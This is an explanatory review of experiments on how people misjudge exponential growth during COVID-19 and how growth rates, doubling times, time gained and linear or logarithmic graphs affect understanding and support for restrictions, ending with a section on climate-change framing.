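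A low cumulative count probably reassured people because they compared it with the population, or with the count in a worse-hit country. On 9 March the United States had 213 confirmed cases, about one for every 1.5 million people, and France had 1,116. Six days later the counts had risen to 1,678 and 4,469, according to Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures*. The American count had doubled about every two days and the French count about every three. Anyone comparing the two on 9 March would have thought the United States much safer, although its count was growing faster.

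The counts also missed many infections. On 12 March Johnson warned that the true number of cases was higher, "perhaps much higher", than tests had confirmed. Undercounting affects the level more than the trend. If tests consistently find a tenth of infections, the count is ten times too low but its doubling time is correct. With a doubling time of three days, that count equals the number of infections about ten days earlier. When testing expands, however, the count rises faster than infections, and the doubling time looks too short.

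By late March some officials were reporting the trend as well. On 24 March, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said that new infections were doubling about every three days (CNN, 2020). He warned that 40,000 people might soon need intensive care in a state with 3,000 intensive care beds (PBS, 2020). Some journalists, including John Burn-Murdoch, drew charts that showed doublings on a logarithmic scale.

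### Three American experiments

Lammers and colleagues tested whether correcting people's beliefs about COVID-19 growth changes their support for restrictions. They ran three studies in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through MTurk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each day from Tuesday 17 March to Saturday 21 March. On average they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose too slowly and in nearly a straight line. They understated the growth by 45.7%. If the count had risen by 10,000, for example, they would have put the rise at about 5,400. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, but they also overestimated the early counts more, so they did not simply think the outbreak was small.

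This study is weaker evidence of exponential growth bias than the laboratory experiments, because participants had to guess past figures instead of continuing a series. Someone who had not followed the news might have picked a plausible number for the week and varied it a little from day to day. Their guesses would form the same flat line even if they understood compounding.

In the second study, a randomly chosen half of the participants read a three-sentence warning before guessing the case counts for 17 to 23 March. It explained that many people wrongly think cases increase at a constant pace, and that American cases were in fact doubling every three days. The warning made their estimates curve upwards more (P = 0.003 for the overall effect on estimates), but corrected only part of the error. These participants also supported social distancing more than the control group did (P = 0.019).

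It isn't clear which part of the warning had this effect. The warning corrected a mistake in reasoning, but it also gave the doubling time, which the control group did not receive. Participants may have become more supportive because they now understood compounding, or because they had learned that the outbreak was growing very fast. They could also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

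The third study addressed the first of these problems by giving all participants the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. They then estimated the number 15 days ahead. The control group did this in one step, while the others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Working in steps made the final estimates 173% higher on average and raised support for distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). Because both groups had the same facts, this is the best evidence in the paper that working through the growth can change attitudes.

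Lammers and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They found a link between the higher estimates and the increase in support (P = 0.011). But they randomly assigned only the method of estimating. People who were already worried may have both given higher numbers and favoured restrictions, which can look like an effect of the estimates in a mediation analysis.

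### The size of the effect

The P values and sample sizes allow a rough calculation of how much support changed. Each study had more than 500 participants, according to TherapyToronto.ca. With two equal groups totalling 500 people, P values of 0.019 and 0.024 correspond to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and with more people the difference would be smaller. At 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. The treatment therefore changed support only a little, even though it changed the estimates a lot.

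Some of the change in the estimates may not be real. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, re-analysed the data from the third study and found that many participants gave unrealistically high numbers at the first step. They suspected that 10% to 15% of respondents had not read the questions properly or had answered at random, which would have pushed the averages up.

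Jäckle and Ettensperger also repeated the experiment in November 2020 with 124 German politics students. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number for 9 April. The researchers also advised one group to double the number every three days and gave it space to write down the intermediate results. This group's estimates were 142% higher than the control group's. It rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale, but its ratings of restaurant closures, compulsory masks and hybrid teaching in schools did not differ significantly from the control group's.

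The replication supports the finding about estimates more firmly than the one about attitudes. The P value for contact restrictions was 0.037 on one test and 0.013 on another. With four measures, a common correction for multiple tests would require a value below 0.0125. Both values are above that threshold, though the second is only slightly above it. The sample of 124 could also have been too small to detect small effects on the other three measures.

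Higher estimates in these experiments were not necessarily more accurate forecasts. Doubling 50,000 cases every three days until 9 April gives 1.6 million. *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020) reports that the United States had 183.5 confirmed cases per 100,000 people a week later, on 16 April. That is about 600,000 cases in total, because growth had slowed, so a student who did the exercise perfectly would have greatly overestimated the number. Participants learned what happens if the doubling time stays the same, but restrictions are meant to lengthen it. An official who used this method to win support would need to state that assumption, or the public could later conclude that the warning had been false.

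### Understanding, fear and precautions

If understanding exponential growth makes people more supportive of restrictions, those who already understand it might also take more precautions. Podkul and colleagues looked for this pattern in surveys from April and May 2020. They asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of 1 million if one person infected two others on the first day and each infected person then infected two more a day. They counted "three weeks" as correct. In Chile, China and Italy, respondents also gave the probability that they would voluntarily wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children home from school and avoid hospitals. The American survey instead asked for opinions on restrictions.

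| Country | Respondents | Answered "three weeks" | People who answered "three weeks", compared with those who answered "two months" | People with more fear or worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 991 | 14.0% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| China | 1,500 | 17.5% | Less willing to take all four precautions | More willing to take three of the four |
| Italy | 775 | 22.1% | No clear difference | More willing to take all four |
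| United States | 3,614 | 13.3% | More supportive of restrictions | More supportive of restrictions |

Podkul and colleagues concluded that campaigns explaining growth rates would probably work less well than direct emotional appeals. Fear was the better predictor in Italy, where respondents who said COVID-19 horrified them were 6 to 11 percentage points more willing to take each precaution. In Chile, fear did not predict willingness to take any of the precautions.

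The American results fit the experiments better. Respondents who answered "three weeks" were more worried about lifting restrictions too quickly. For a typical political independent, the predicted probability of this worry was about 90% with that answer and nearly 20 points lower with "a year". Understanding was more weakly related to support for stay-at-home orders. Lammers and colleagues also asked Americans about policy, so this is the closest comparison, and it does not contradict their finding.

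The flu question is a doubtful measure of understanding. Taken literally, it describes an outbreak that triples every day and reaches 1 million people in about 13 days, so "two weeks" would be the best answer. "Three weeks" is right if the total doubles daily. Some respondents marked wrong may have understood growth very well, which could have hidden a real relationship.

The survey also tested a general skill, whereas the experiments changed what people believed about a particular outbreak. Someone can solve the flu problem without knowing how fast COVID-19 is spreading nearby, and people who can't solve it may have heard a doubling time on the news. In related American experiments, Øptimus Analytics' *The Coronavirus Exponential* found that people struggled to calculate exponential growth but understood its general nature. That general understanding may be enough to decide whether to stay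 at home.

Banerjee and colleagues showed 334 MTurk users in 43 countries three weeks of real COVID-19 case counts from unnamed countries. Participants predicted the counts for the next two weeks and earned a bonus if they came within 5%. For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median prediction for the second of those weeks was 1,081 cases, while the true average was 9,189. Participants who saw the data as numbers made smaller errors than those who saw a graph.

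People who made larger errors reported taking fewer precautions in the previous week, such as keeping a distance and washing their hands. They were also more tolerant of others who went to gatherings or shopping centres, and more satisfied with their government. But the link with their own precautions was weak. In the regressions without other variables, prediction errors on the paid tasks explained less than 1% of the variation in reported precautions. Based on the model, someone who expected no growth would score only about 0.2 standard deviations lower on reported precautions than someone who predicted correctly.

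Banerjee and colleagues did not claim that the errors caused people to take fewer precautions. They were puzzled that participants in countries with more cases made larger errors than those in countries with fewer. People evidently did not learn to predict a growing outbreak by living through it, at least not within a few weeks.

### From intention to behaviour

Lammers and colleagues measured only support for lockdowns, not whether people stayed at home. A Danish trial shows how far people's actions can fall short of their stated intentions. In March and April 2020, Falco and Zaccagni (2021, *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*) sent randomly chosen residents one of several reminders to stay at home, while a control group received none. They asked people whether they planned to go out the next day, and in a second survey whether they had gone out. Their main analysis covered 5,310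 people.

Reminders about the danger to readers or their families raised the intention to stay at home but had no significant effect on what people later reported doing, except among those in poor health. Fewer than 15% of respondents had planned to stay at home all day, and 42% of those went out anyway. The reminders warned of "very serious respiratory problems", so they resembled the emotional appeals that Podkul and colleagues recommended. Appeals to fear may therefore have the same difficulty as lessons about growth.

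*When behavioural science can make a difference in times of COVID-19* (Krpan, Makki and colleagues, 2020) tested four interventions on 2,637 people in Britain and the United States and asked about their behaviour afterwards. One intervention described situations in which people break the rules because of a misconception, then explained the mistake. It reduced the number of outings and the hours spent outside among people who had recently started distancing. Among those who had started early, the interventions tended to backfire. None of the four taught people about exponential growth, so the trial shows only that correcting a belief can sometimes affect behaviour.

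Making an outbreak seem worse can also discourage people. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* describes research by Akesson and colleagues, who found that people who believed COVID-19 was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. They may have felt that they would catch it whatever they did. In their experiments, Lammers and colleagues asked participants how many cases there would be if growth continued, but not how many they could prevent by slowing it.

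## Which figures convey growth best: growth rates, doubling times or time gained?

An outbreak that grows by 26% a day doubles every 3 days, so a health ministry can publish either figure. It can also describe the benefit of slowing the outbreak as the number of cases avoided by a certain date or as the extra time before cases reach a certain number. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested which of these descriptions people understand best. They ran an online experiment with 459 students on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops.

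### One outbreak described in four ways

All the students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without any measures, cases would grow by 26% a day. Hand-washing, social distancing and similar measures would slow the growth to 9% a day. About half the students saw these growth rates, and the others saw the equivalent doubling times of 3 and 8 days. In each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long the country would take to reach 1 million cases. This made four randomly assigned groups of 111 to 116 students.

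Each student answered one question about the fast growth, one about the slow growth and one about the difference the measures would make. They received a flat fee of 10 Swiss francs and agreed to work without a calculator. They typed their answers into an empty box with no unit label, so they could not infer the size of the correct answer from the form.

The cases avoided are the difference between two forecasts for day 30:

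974 × 1.26³⁰ − 974 × 1.09³⁰ ≈ 999,000 − 13,000 = 986,000

To find the time t until the outbreak reaches M cases, one solves N₀(1 + r)ᵗ = M, which gives

t = ln(M/N₀) / ln(1 + r)

Cases reach 1 million after 30 days at 26% daily growth and after about 80 days at 9%, so the measures gain about 50 days. On a graph of both outbreaks, the cases avoided are the vertical gap between the curves on day 30, and the time gained is the horizontal gap at 1 million cases.

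With doubling times, the second calculation needs no logarithms. The 974 cases have to double about ten times to reach 1 million, which takes 10 × 3 = 30 days without measures and 10 × 8 = 80 days with them. In general, if the threshold is n doublings away and the measures lengthen the doubling time from T₁ to T₂, then

time gained = n(T₂ − T₁)

The table shows how the students did. For the questions about reaching 1 million cases, underestimating growth means giving too many days.

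| Question | Figures shown | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth: cases after 30 days | Growth rate | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Fast growth: cases after 30 days | Doubling time | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Fast growth: days to 1 million | Growth rate | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Fast growth: days to 1 million | Doubling time | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| Slow growth: cases after 30 days | Growth rate | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
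| Slow growth: cases after 30 days | Doubling time | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Slow growth: days to 1 million | Growth rate | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Slow growth: days to 1 million | Doubling time | 80 | 80 | 28% |
| Measures: cases avoided | Growth rate | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Measures: cases avoided | Doubling time | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Measures: days gained | Growth rate | 50 | 60 | 44% |
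| Measures: days gained | Doubling time | 50 | 50 | 36% |

For fast growth, using doubling times lowered the share of underestimates by more than 20 percentage points, and asking for time instead of cases lowered it by almost 50. For slow growth, doubling times helped about as much as they did for fast growth, but asking for time lowered the share by only 11 to 13 points, and the 11-point drop could have been due to chance.

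### Why doubling times and questions about time help

A student who knows only that cases grow by 26% a day has to multiply 974 by 1.26 thirty times, which hardly anyone can do mentally. A student who knows that cases double every 3 days can instead double 974 ten times. The median answers suggest that many students tried this. For fast growth the median was 256,000, which is 1,000 doubled eight times, so the median student may have rounded 974 up to 1,000 and stopped two doublings short. For slow growth, rounding the 3.75 doublings in 30 days up to four gives about 15,600 cases, close to the median of 15,000.

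Kucharski points out that although cases grow exponentially, the number of doublings grows linearly. If cases have risen from 500 to 1,000 in a week and growth continues at the same pace, they will reach 8,000 after three more doublings, or three weeks, even though 8,000 may still seem far away.

It is less clear why asking people about time helps. Part of the reason is that misjudging the growth rate causes a much smaller error in a date than in a case count. Someone who took the growth to be 20% a day instead of 26% would expect 231,000 cases after 30 days, less than a quarter of the correct 1 million. Asked when cases would reach 1 million, the same person would say after 38 days instead of 30, which is about a quarter too late.

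This would bring the median closer to the truth, but it can't explain why fewer students underestimated growth, because the same person would underestimate it either way. The students who had to give a time must have approached the problem differently. Anyone who added 26% of the original 974 cases each day would have expected the millionth case to take almost 11 years.

Some of the students may have been guessing. Among those who saw growth rates, the median answers to the three time questions were 30, 90 and 60 days, or one, three and two months. A month is a natural guess for an outbreak in the news, and for fast growth it happened to be correct. The experiment had no fast-growth question with an answer that was harder to guess, such as 43 days, to separate guessing from understanding.

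### Mitigation bias

Mitigation bias means underestimating the benefit of slowing exponential growth. In the Swiss scenario, the measures cut the daily growth rate by about two thirds but avoid nearly 99% of the cases expected by day 30. The median student who saw growth rates thought the measures would avoid 8,600 cases, less than 1% of the correct number. Doubling times raised the median to 82,000, but 87% of the students who saw them still underestimated the benefit, not significantly fewer than the 94% who saw growth rates. The proportion fell to 44% and 36% only when students were asked about the days gained.

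People who underestimate how fast an outbreak will grow should also underestimate the benefit of measures that slow it. But many students estimated an even smaller benefit than their own forecasts implied. A student who expects 15,000 cases without the measures and 5,000 with them, for example, would reasonably answer that the measures avoid 10,000. Among students who estimated the number of cases avoided before making their forecasts, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a number smaller than the difference between their two forecasts.

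In their 2021 paper, Schonger and Sele estimated the size of this shortfall from the same data. If a student's forecasts are h for fast growth and l for slow growth, and m is the number of cases the student thinks the measures avoid, their model is

m = δ(h − l)

A student whose answers were consistent would have a δ of 1. Among students who saw the question about the measures first, the estimated δ was 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. These figures probably exaggerate the shortfall, because the analysis excluded students who thought the measures would avoid at least as many cases as they had forecast in total. Those answers are illogical, but excluding them removes errors in only one direction. The earlier comparison included these students and still found that significantly more than half of all students underestimated the effect of the measures.

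When the growth questions came first, δ was much higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. Officials might therefore explain the benefit of a measure better by first giving the projected cases with and without it. But in the experiment the students had to make those projections themselves, and most were far too low, so an answer consistent with them was often still wrong.

### Limits of the findings

Schonger and Sele concluded that combining doubling times with a question about time "fully eliminates" mitigation bias. That is true of the median answer, but 36% of the students in that group still underestimated the benefit. The median can also be accurate when individual answers are far too high or too low, as it was among the conference researchers who estimated 30 years of compound interest. At least half of the students who saw growth rates thought the measures would gain 60 days or more, so this version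 led many to overestimate the benefit.

An intervention that corrects the average can even make some people less accurate. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) found this in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, where they taught American online workers the rule of 72 in a video lesson. Participants then answered 68% of questions about compound interest correctly, compared with 39% in a control group. The researchers also asked participants to value the same future payment described in two ways, for example as $20 in 36 days and as the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day. Someone who understands compounding should value both about equally.

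The video lesson on the rule of 72 made people value the investments more highly, even if they had already overestimated the growth, and did not improve their decisions on average. Decisions improved only in a second experiment, which added practice questions and individual feedback. A version of the video that left out the rule but kept the stories of small sums growing into fortunes raised valuations about as much as the full lesson. Impressive examples can evidently make people expect more growth without helping them estimate it accurately.

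The Swiss students were not typical of the public. In the two groups that estimated cases, the median age was 23, and the most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture. Most already knew about the bias. Even in the groups that estimated time, 66% thought the other students had put the millionth case too late, although the median answer for fast growth was exactly right. The outbreak was hypothetical and the students got no reward for accuracy, so they had little reason to think hard. The experiment did not measure support for real restrictions.

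The numbers also made doubling times unusually easy to use. The 30 days contained exactly ten doublings of 3 days each, which take 974 to almost 1 million. Doubling times might help less if cases doubled every 3.7 days and the threshold were 300,000.

Officials can avoid much of the difficulty by doing the calculation for readers. The students had to work out the number of cases or days themselves, but a ministry can publish "about 985,000 cases avoided" or "about 50 days gained". The experiment did not test how people interpret such statements, so it is most relevant when readers see only a growth rate or a doubling time and have to work out the outcome. In 2021, Schonger and Sele suggested that policymakers consider requiring sellers of financial products to disclose doubling times and even the final sum due.

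Time gained can also mislead if it appears alone. An outbreak must double ten times to grow from 974 cases to 1 million, so adding five days to the doubling time delays the millionth case by 50 days, whether the doubling time rises from 3 days to 8 or from 30 to 35. But the slower outbreak would take 300 days to reach 1 million even without measures, and after the first 30 days the measures would have prevented only about 180 cases. Readers therefore also need to know when the outbreak would reach the threshold without measures.

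Doubling times become awkward when growth is close to zero. At 2% a day, cases double in 35 days, and at 1% they double in 70. If cases are constant there is no doubling time, and if they fall by 1% a day they halve in 69 days. A small change in a growth rate near zero can turn a long doubling time into a long halving time. For this reason, *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* recommends doubling times more for an epidemic that is clearly growing than for one switching between growth and decline.

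No one appears to have repeated the Swiss comparison. The 2021 paper analyses two of the original four groups, so it isn't independent confirmation. The German students in Jäckle and Ettensperger's experiment practised doubling in steps, but none of them worked from a growth rate. *Finding Effective Communication Formats to Correct the Exponential Growth Bias* (Khan, Mukherjee and Levine, 2022) is a conference poster on a study of 300 people, in which those who understood exponential growth better were more likely to follow restrictions. Its abstract does not report which format worked best. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* varied the scale of a graph instead of how the growth rate was expressed.

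## Should growth be drawn on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

In the spring of 2020, some newspapers drew COVID-19 counts on a linear scale and others on a logarithmic one, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Researchers who compared the two scales reached opposite conclusions. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, recommended the linear scale for the general public, at least as the default. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* favoured the logarithmic scale. Differences in what participants had to do with the graphs explain much of the disagreement.

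### Reading amounts

Romano and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a graph of total American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, randomly assigning 987 to a linear scale and 1,087 to a logarithmic one. They then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. About 84% of the linear group correctly chose the later period, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group.

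The logarithmic group did worse than chance, so many people must have misread the graph. The logarithmic curve climbed more in the earlier period because the death toll had multiplied more then. Someone who picked the steeper part would have been right about percentage growth. The question therefore favoured the linear scale, which shows the number of added deaths directly. It was still a reasonable question, since newspaper readers may well want to know how many people died in a given week.

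The same thing happened, to a greater degree, when Romano and colleagues asked a similar question about an invented disease. Their regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. *Is my visualization better than yours?* tested 95 students in Vilnius and also found the linear graph better for questions about amounts, but worse for a question about how an outbreak would develop.

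| Question | Experiment | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which period did deaths increase more? | Romano and colleagues | 84% | 41% |
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | Vilnius | 86% | 42% |
| Between which days did Spain's cases rise more? | Vilnius | 95% | 42% |
| Did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic grow? | Vilnius | 93% | 54% |
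| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | Vilnius | 60% | 96% |

Many of the Vilnius students read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. Spain's figure on day 6 was halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300 on a logarithmic scale, but many students answered 500.

This mistake may also explain why the logarithmic group in the American experiment made higher forecasts. Its members predicted an average of 71,250 deaths by 25 April, compared with 63,429 in the linear group. The actual number was 54,256. A commenter on a blog post by Romano and colleagues pointed out that the logarithmic axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. The correct point for 25 April was 73% of the way up that gap. Someone who continued the curve to the right height but thought the gap was evenly divided would have answered about 76,000.

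The linear group did not forecast well either. Romano and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it fell between about 49,200 and 62,600, the 95% range of a standard statistical model. Using regressions, they estimated that about 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave accurate forecasts.

### Seeing that growth is exponential

In the experiment that favoured the logarithmic scale, researchers in Salzburg explained both scales to 122 volunteers, then showed each volunteer the first 20 days of five invented outbreaks on both kinds of graph. The outbreaks would reach between 2,000 and 10,000 cases, and the volunteers estimated the number of cases on day 30.

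For the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from the logarithmic graphs were close to the correct 2,000, while those from the linear graphs were too low. Estimates from the logarithmic graphs were also more accurate at 34% a day. At 36% to 38%, the logarithmic scale had little advantage over a linear graph whose axis fitted the data. The growth rates fell gradually, so anyone who continued the logarithmic line at its latest slope would have overestimated. This may have partly offset the usual underestimation.

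Nearly all the Vilnius students who saw a logarithmic graph recognised that the Czech outbreak would follow Spain's, but they were not good at forecasting the number of cases. The regression results imply an average forecast of about 1,100 cases, compared with the correct 640. The linear group's forecasts were too low by a similar factor.

Robinson (2022), in *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale*, tested forecasting and estimation separately. When participants drew the continuation of a trend, their forecasts of fast growth were clearly too low on a linear scale and better on a logarithmic one. When they estimated quantities from a graph, they were less accurate on the logarithmic scale at large values, which Robinson attributes to anchoring and rounding. According to *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic*, a talk about this research, the same 300 or so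 people completed all the experiments, so the contrast isn't due to different participants.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, reported that logarithmic graphs made forecasts less accurate, but this result depends on how the data are analysed. They tested 266 people on real case counts and 403 on an invented outbreak. In both experiments, their planned analysis showed no significant difference between the scales. A difference appeared when they capped more of the extreme answers and analysed all the forecasts together. They had sensible reasons for the change, including obvious outliers that the original plan left in, but they made it after seeing the data.

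Logarithmic graphs led to more overestimates with the real counts but fewer with the invented outbreak. Most forecasts were too low whichever scale people saw (77% in the first experiment and 72% in the second).

### The range of the axis

The Salzburg researchers also varied where the vertical axis ended. One version stopped at 1,000 cases, which suited the first 20 days. The other went up to 10,000, as it would if the graph also showed a country with a much larger outbreak. For the three fastest outbreaks, the linear graph with the longer axis produced the lowest estimates, although the evidence was borderline for one of them.

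On that graph, the data took up only the bottom tenth of the height, so the curve looked almost flat. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, raising the top from 1,000 to 10,000 shrinks the curve by only a quarter, and the longer axis made no clear difference to the volunteers' estimates. This flattening on linear graphs was a practical problem in March 2020, when many people compared their own country with Italy. Britain's early exponential growth was hard to see on a linear graph scaled to fit Italy's cases.

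Ryan and Evers found a different pattern when they showed a country either alone or beside the ten countries with the most cases. Adding those ten countries lowered ratings of danger more on logarithmic graphs than on linear ones. The effect was small, and participants rated danger instead of estimating cases, so the finding does not directly contradict the Salzburg result. But it suggests that a logarithmic scale won't remove every effect of comparison with a worse-hit country.

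### Noticing that growth is slowing

Growth can slow for weeks before the slowdown is obvious on a linear graph. In the example below, a total of 1,000 cases doubles in the first week and then grows by a smaller percentage each week. The last column shows how far the line climbs on a logarithmic graph that allows 10 millimetres for each doubling.

| Week | Growth | Total at end of week | Cases added | Climb on logarithmic graph |
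|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 mm |
| 2 | 80% | 3,600 | 1,600 | 8.5 mm |
| 3 | 60% | 5,760 | 2,160 | 6.8 mm |
| 4 | 40% | 8,064 | 2,304 | 4.9 mm |
| 5 | 30% | 10,483 | 2,419 | 3.8 mm |

The linear curve gets steeper every week because the number of new cases keeps rising, while the logarithmic line starts to bend in the second week.

There is some evidence that people are good at seeing such bends. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, showed 311 people sets of 20 small graphs and asked which graph looked most different. One graph in each set curved more or less than the others, but all started and ended at about the same heights. Participants found the odd one out 65% of the time on a logarithmic scale and 47% of the time on a linear scale.

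The advantage depended on the shapes of the graphs. The scale made no difference when a strongly curved graph appeared among nearly straight ones, and the linear scale was better when the odd one out was moderately curved. Robinson and colleagues concluded that a curve among lines is easier to spot than a line among curves. On a logarithmic graph, slowing growth looks like a line that has started to curve, so it should be relatively easy to notice. But the experiment used only rising exponential curves with different shapes, not growth that slowed partway through.

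Ryan and Evers came closer to testing this with real outbreaks. Participants expected less growth in countries where growth was slowing than in those where it was steady, and the scale did not significantly change that difference. Danger ratings fell further on the logarithmic graphs. The two sets of countries also differed in wealth and in how long their outbreaks had lasted, which makes the comparison less clear.

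In another of their experiments, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. People who saw a logarithmic graph were no more accurate than those who saw a linear one, even though the logarithmic graph should have made the task easy, because its steepest line doubles soonest. The slope evidently doesn't help readers who don't know what it means.

A flattening logarithmic curve can also reassure people too much. Romano and colleagues suggested that it made some participants think the epidemic had reached a plateau. But the American death toll rose by another 15,000 in the following week. A caption that reports a falling growth rate could prevent this misunderstanding by also giving the number of new deaths.

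### Worry and support for restrictions

Romano and colleagues also reported that the scale changed policy preferences, but a simple comparison of their two groups does not support this. The groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing non-essential businesses (P = 0.62) or for a tax to pay for masks (P = 0.78), in how long they wanted the closures to last (P = 0.46), or in how often they would wear a mask (P = 0.97). The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but chance could explain that difference too (P = 0.08).

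The policy differences appeared only after adjustment for participants' other answers. The adjusted results suggest that people shown the linear graph wanted closures to last 17 days longer, but were less supportive of closing businesses and would wear masks less often. They were also more willing to support the tax.

Romano and colleagues adjusted for worry, forecasts, confidence and answers to the comprehension questions, all of which they measured after people had seen the graph. The graph could have affected any of these, whereas it couldn't change age or sex, which would be safe to adjust for. The adjustment in effect compares people who gave the same answers. Among those who answered correctly about the invented disease, it compares nearly all of the linear group with the tenth of the logarithmic group who could read the graph. That tenth probably knew more mathematics and may have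 had different political views. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but not these subgroups, so the unadjusted results are a better guide.

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a linear graph of the country's cases, another saw a logarithmic graph and a control group saw neither. All three gave practically the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

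A graph could not have raised support much, since 54% of respondents gave the maximum score of 10. A reassuring graph could still have lowered support, but it didn't. Sevi and colleagues thought Canadians might have already made up their minds, or had seen so many graphs in the news that one more made no difference. They could not tell which explanation was right, and warned against assuming the result would hold elsewhere.

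Ryan and Evers did find differences in an experiment with 891 people, where those who saw logarithmic graphs gave lower ratings for growth, danger and the need for restrictions. In another experiment, 265 people gave ratings on seven-point scales. The average growth rating was 5.30 with linear graphs and 4.48 with logarithmic ones. The ratings for danger (5.85 and 5.67) and the need for restrictions (5.42 and 5.16) were much closer.

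In the larger experiment, people who saw a logarithmic graph of American cases were also less inclined to increase their mask use (P = 0.0003). The smaller experiment found no such difference in answers about mask-wearing in general, which Ryan and Evers attribute to a less sensitive question. Another possible explanation is that a graph influences what people say about the outbreak it shows more than it changes their settled opinions, which would fit the Canadian results.

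Lower ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because there is no correct score for how dangerous an outbreak is. Choices other than the scale can also affect such judgements. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022), Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues showed 2,549 people the same death figures in 34 displays and found that plotting cumulative totals consistently affected how much risk they perceived.

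### Both scales, labels and explanations

Romano and colleagues suggested that publications that did not want to use the linear scale alone could show linear and logarithmic graphs side by side. They had considered testing this combination but decided to keep their two groups larger instead. They suspected that people who saw both graphs would rely on the linear one. None of the other experiments described here tested the combination either, so its benefits are still a guess.

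Short explanations of logarithmic graphs have had mixed results. Romano and colleagues introduced their graphs with text modelled on explanations in the *New York Times*, and most of the logarithmic group still misread the graph. Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video of under two minutes about logarithmic graphs, which narrowed the difference in ratings between the two scales but did not remove it. In their smaller experiment, only 43% of participants could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph even after an explanation.

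Extra labels may help more, at least when combined with instructions, as they were in the Vilnius training. Among students with the logarithmic graph, the share who knew when Spain's cases had risen more increased from 42% to 73% in the humanities and from 42% to 96% in computer science. Among those with the linear graph, the share who matched the Czech outbreak with Spain's rose from 61% to 93%.

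A designer can also divide the data between several panels. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compared five ways of showing values that ranged from very small to very large, with 26 or 27 participants for each. People consistently read the linear graph inaccurately. They read single values about equally well from the logarithmic graph and the other three designs, but a design with separate panels was best for judging differences between values of similar size. For a growing outbreak, one panel could show the early weeks on an axis that fits them and another could show the whole period. However, the experiment did not test how well people forecast growth.

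## Does climate communication work better when it reports change instead of the current level?

Climate researchers have rarely tested whether reporting change works better than reporting the current level. Most of their experiments compare two ways of presenting the same change. Some presentations make warming seem more serious, but there is little evidence that they lead people to act or to support climate policies.

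These experiments also address a different error from the one in the COVID-19 studies, because warming doesn't compound as an early outbreak does. Some feedbacks amplify warming, as when melting ice uncovers darker water that absorbs more heat, but the temperature doesn't rise by the same percentage each year. A percentage rise wouldn't have a clear meaning in Celsius or Fahrenheit anyway, because both scales have arbitrary zero points. A rise from 10 °C to 11 °C is 10%, while the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8 degrees, is 3.6%.

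With warming, the more likely error is failing to notice a slow change at all. Ordinary variation between winters hides the trend, and people come to see recent winters as normal. Writers on climate often call this the "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Climate communicators mainly need to help people notice a gradual change and give it enough weight.

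### Reporting the speed of warming

Rate-of-change framing describes how fast the climate is warming. Suppose a town's average temperature rose by 0.5 °C between 1920 and 1970 and by 1 °C between 1970 and 2020. A report could say that the town is 1.5 °C warmer than in 1920, or that it has been warming by 0.2 °C per decade since 1970, twice as fast as in the previous 50 years.

It's unclear whether people would worry more about warming per decade or total warming. Comparing the current rate with past rates shows that warming has sped up, but 0.2 °C per decade sounds even less alarming than 1.5 °C in total. The usual headline figures already report a change, since they compare today's temperature with an earlier period. Few experiments, if any, have tested whether people respond differently to the two measures.

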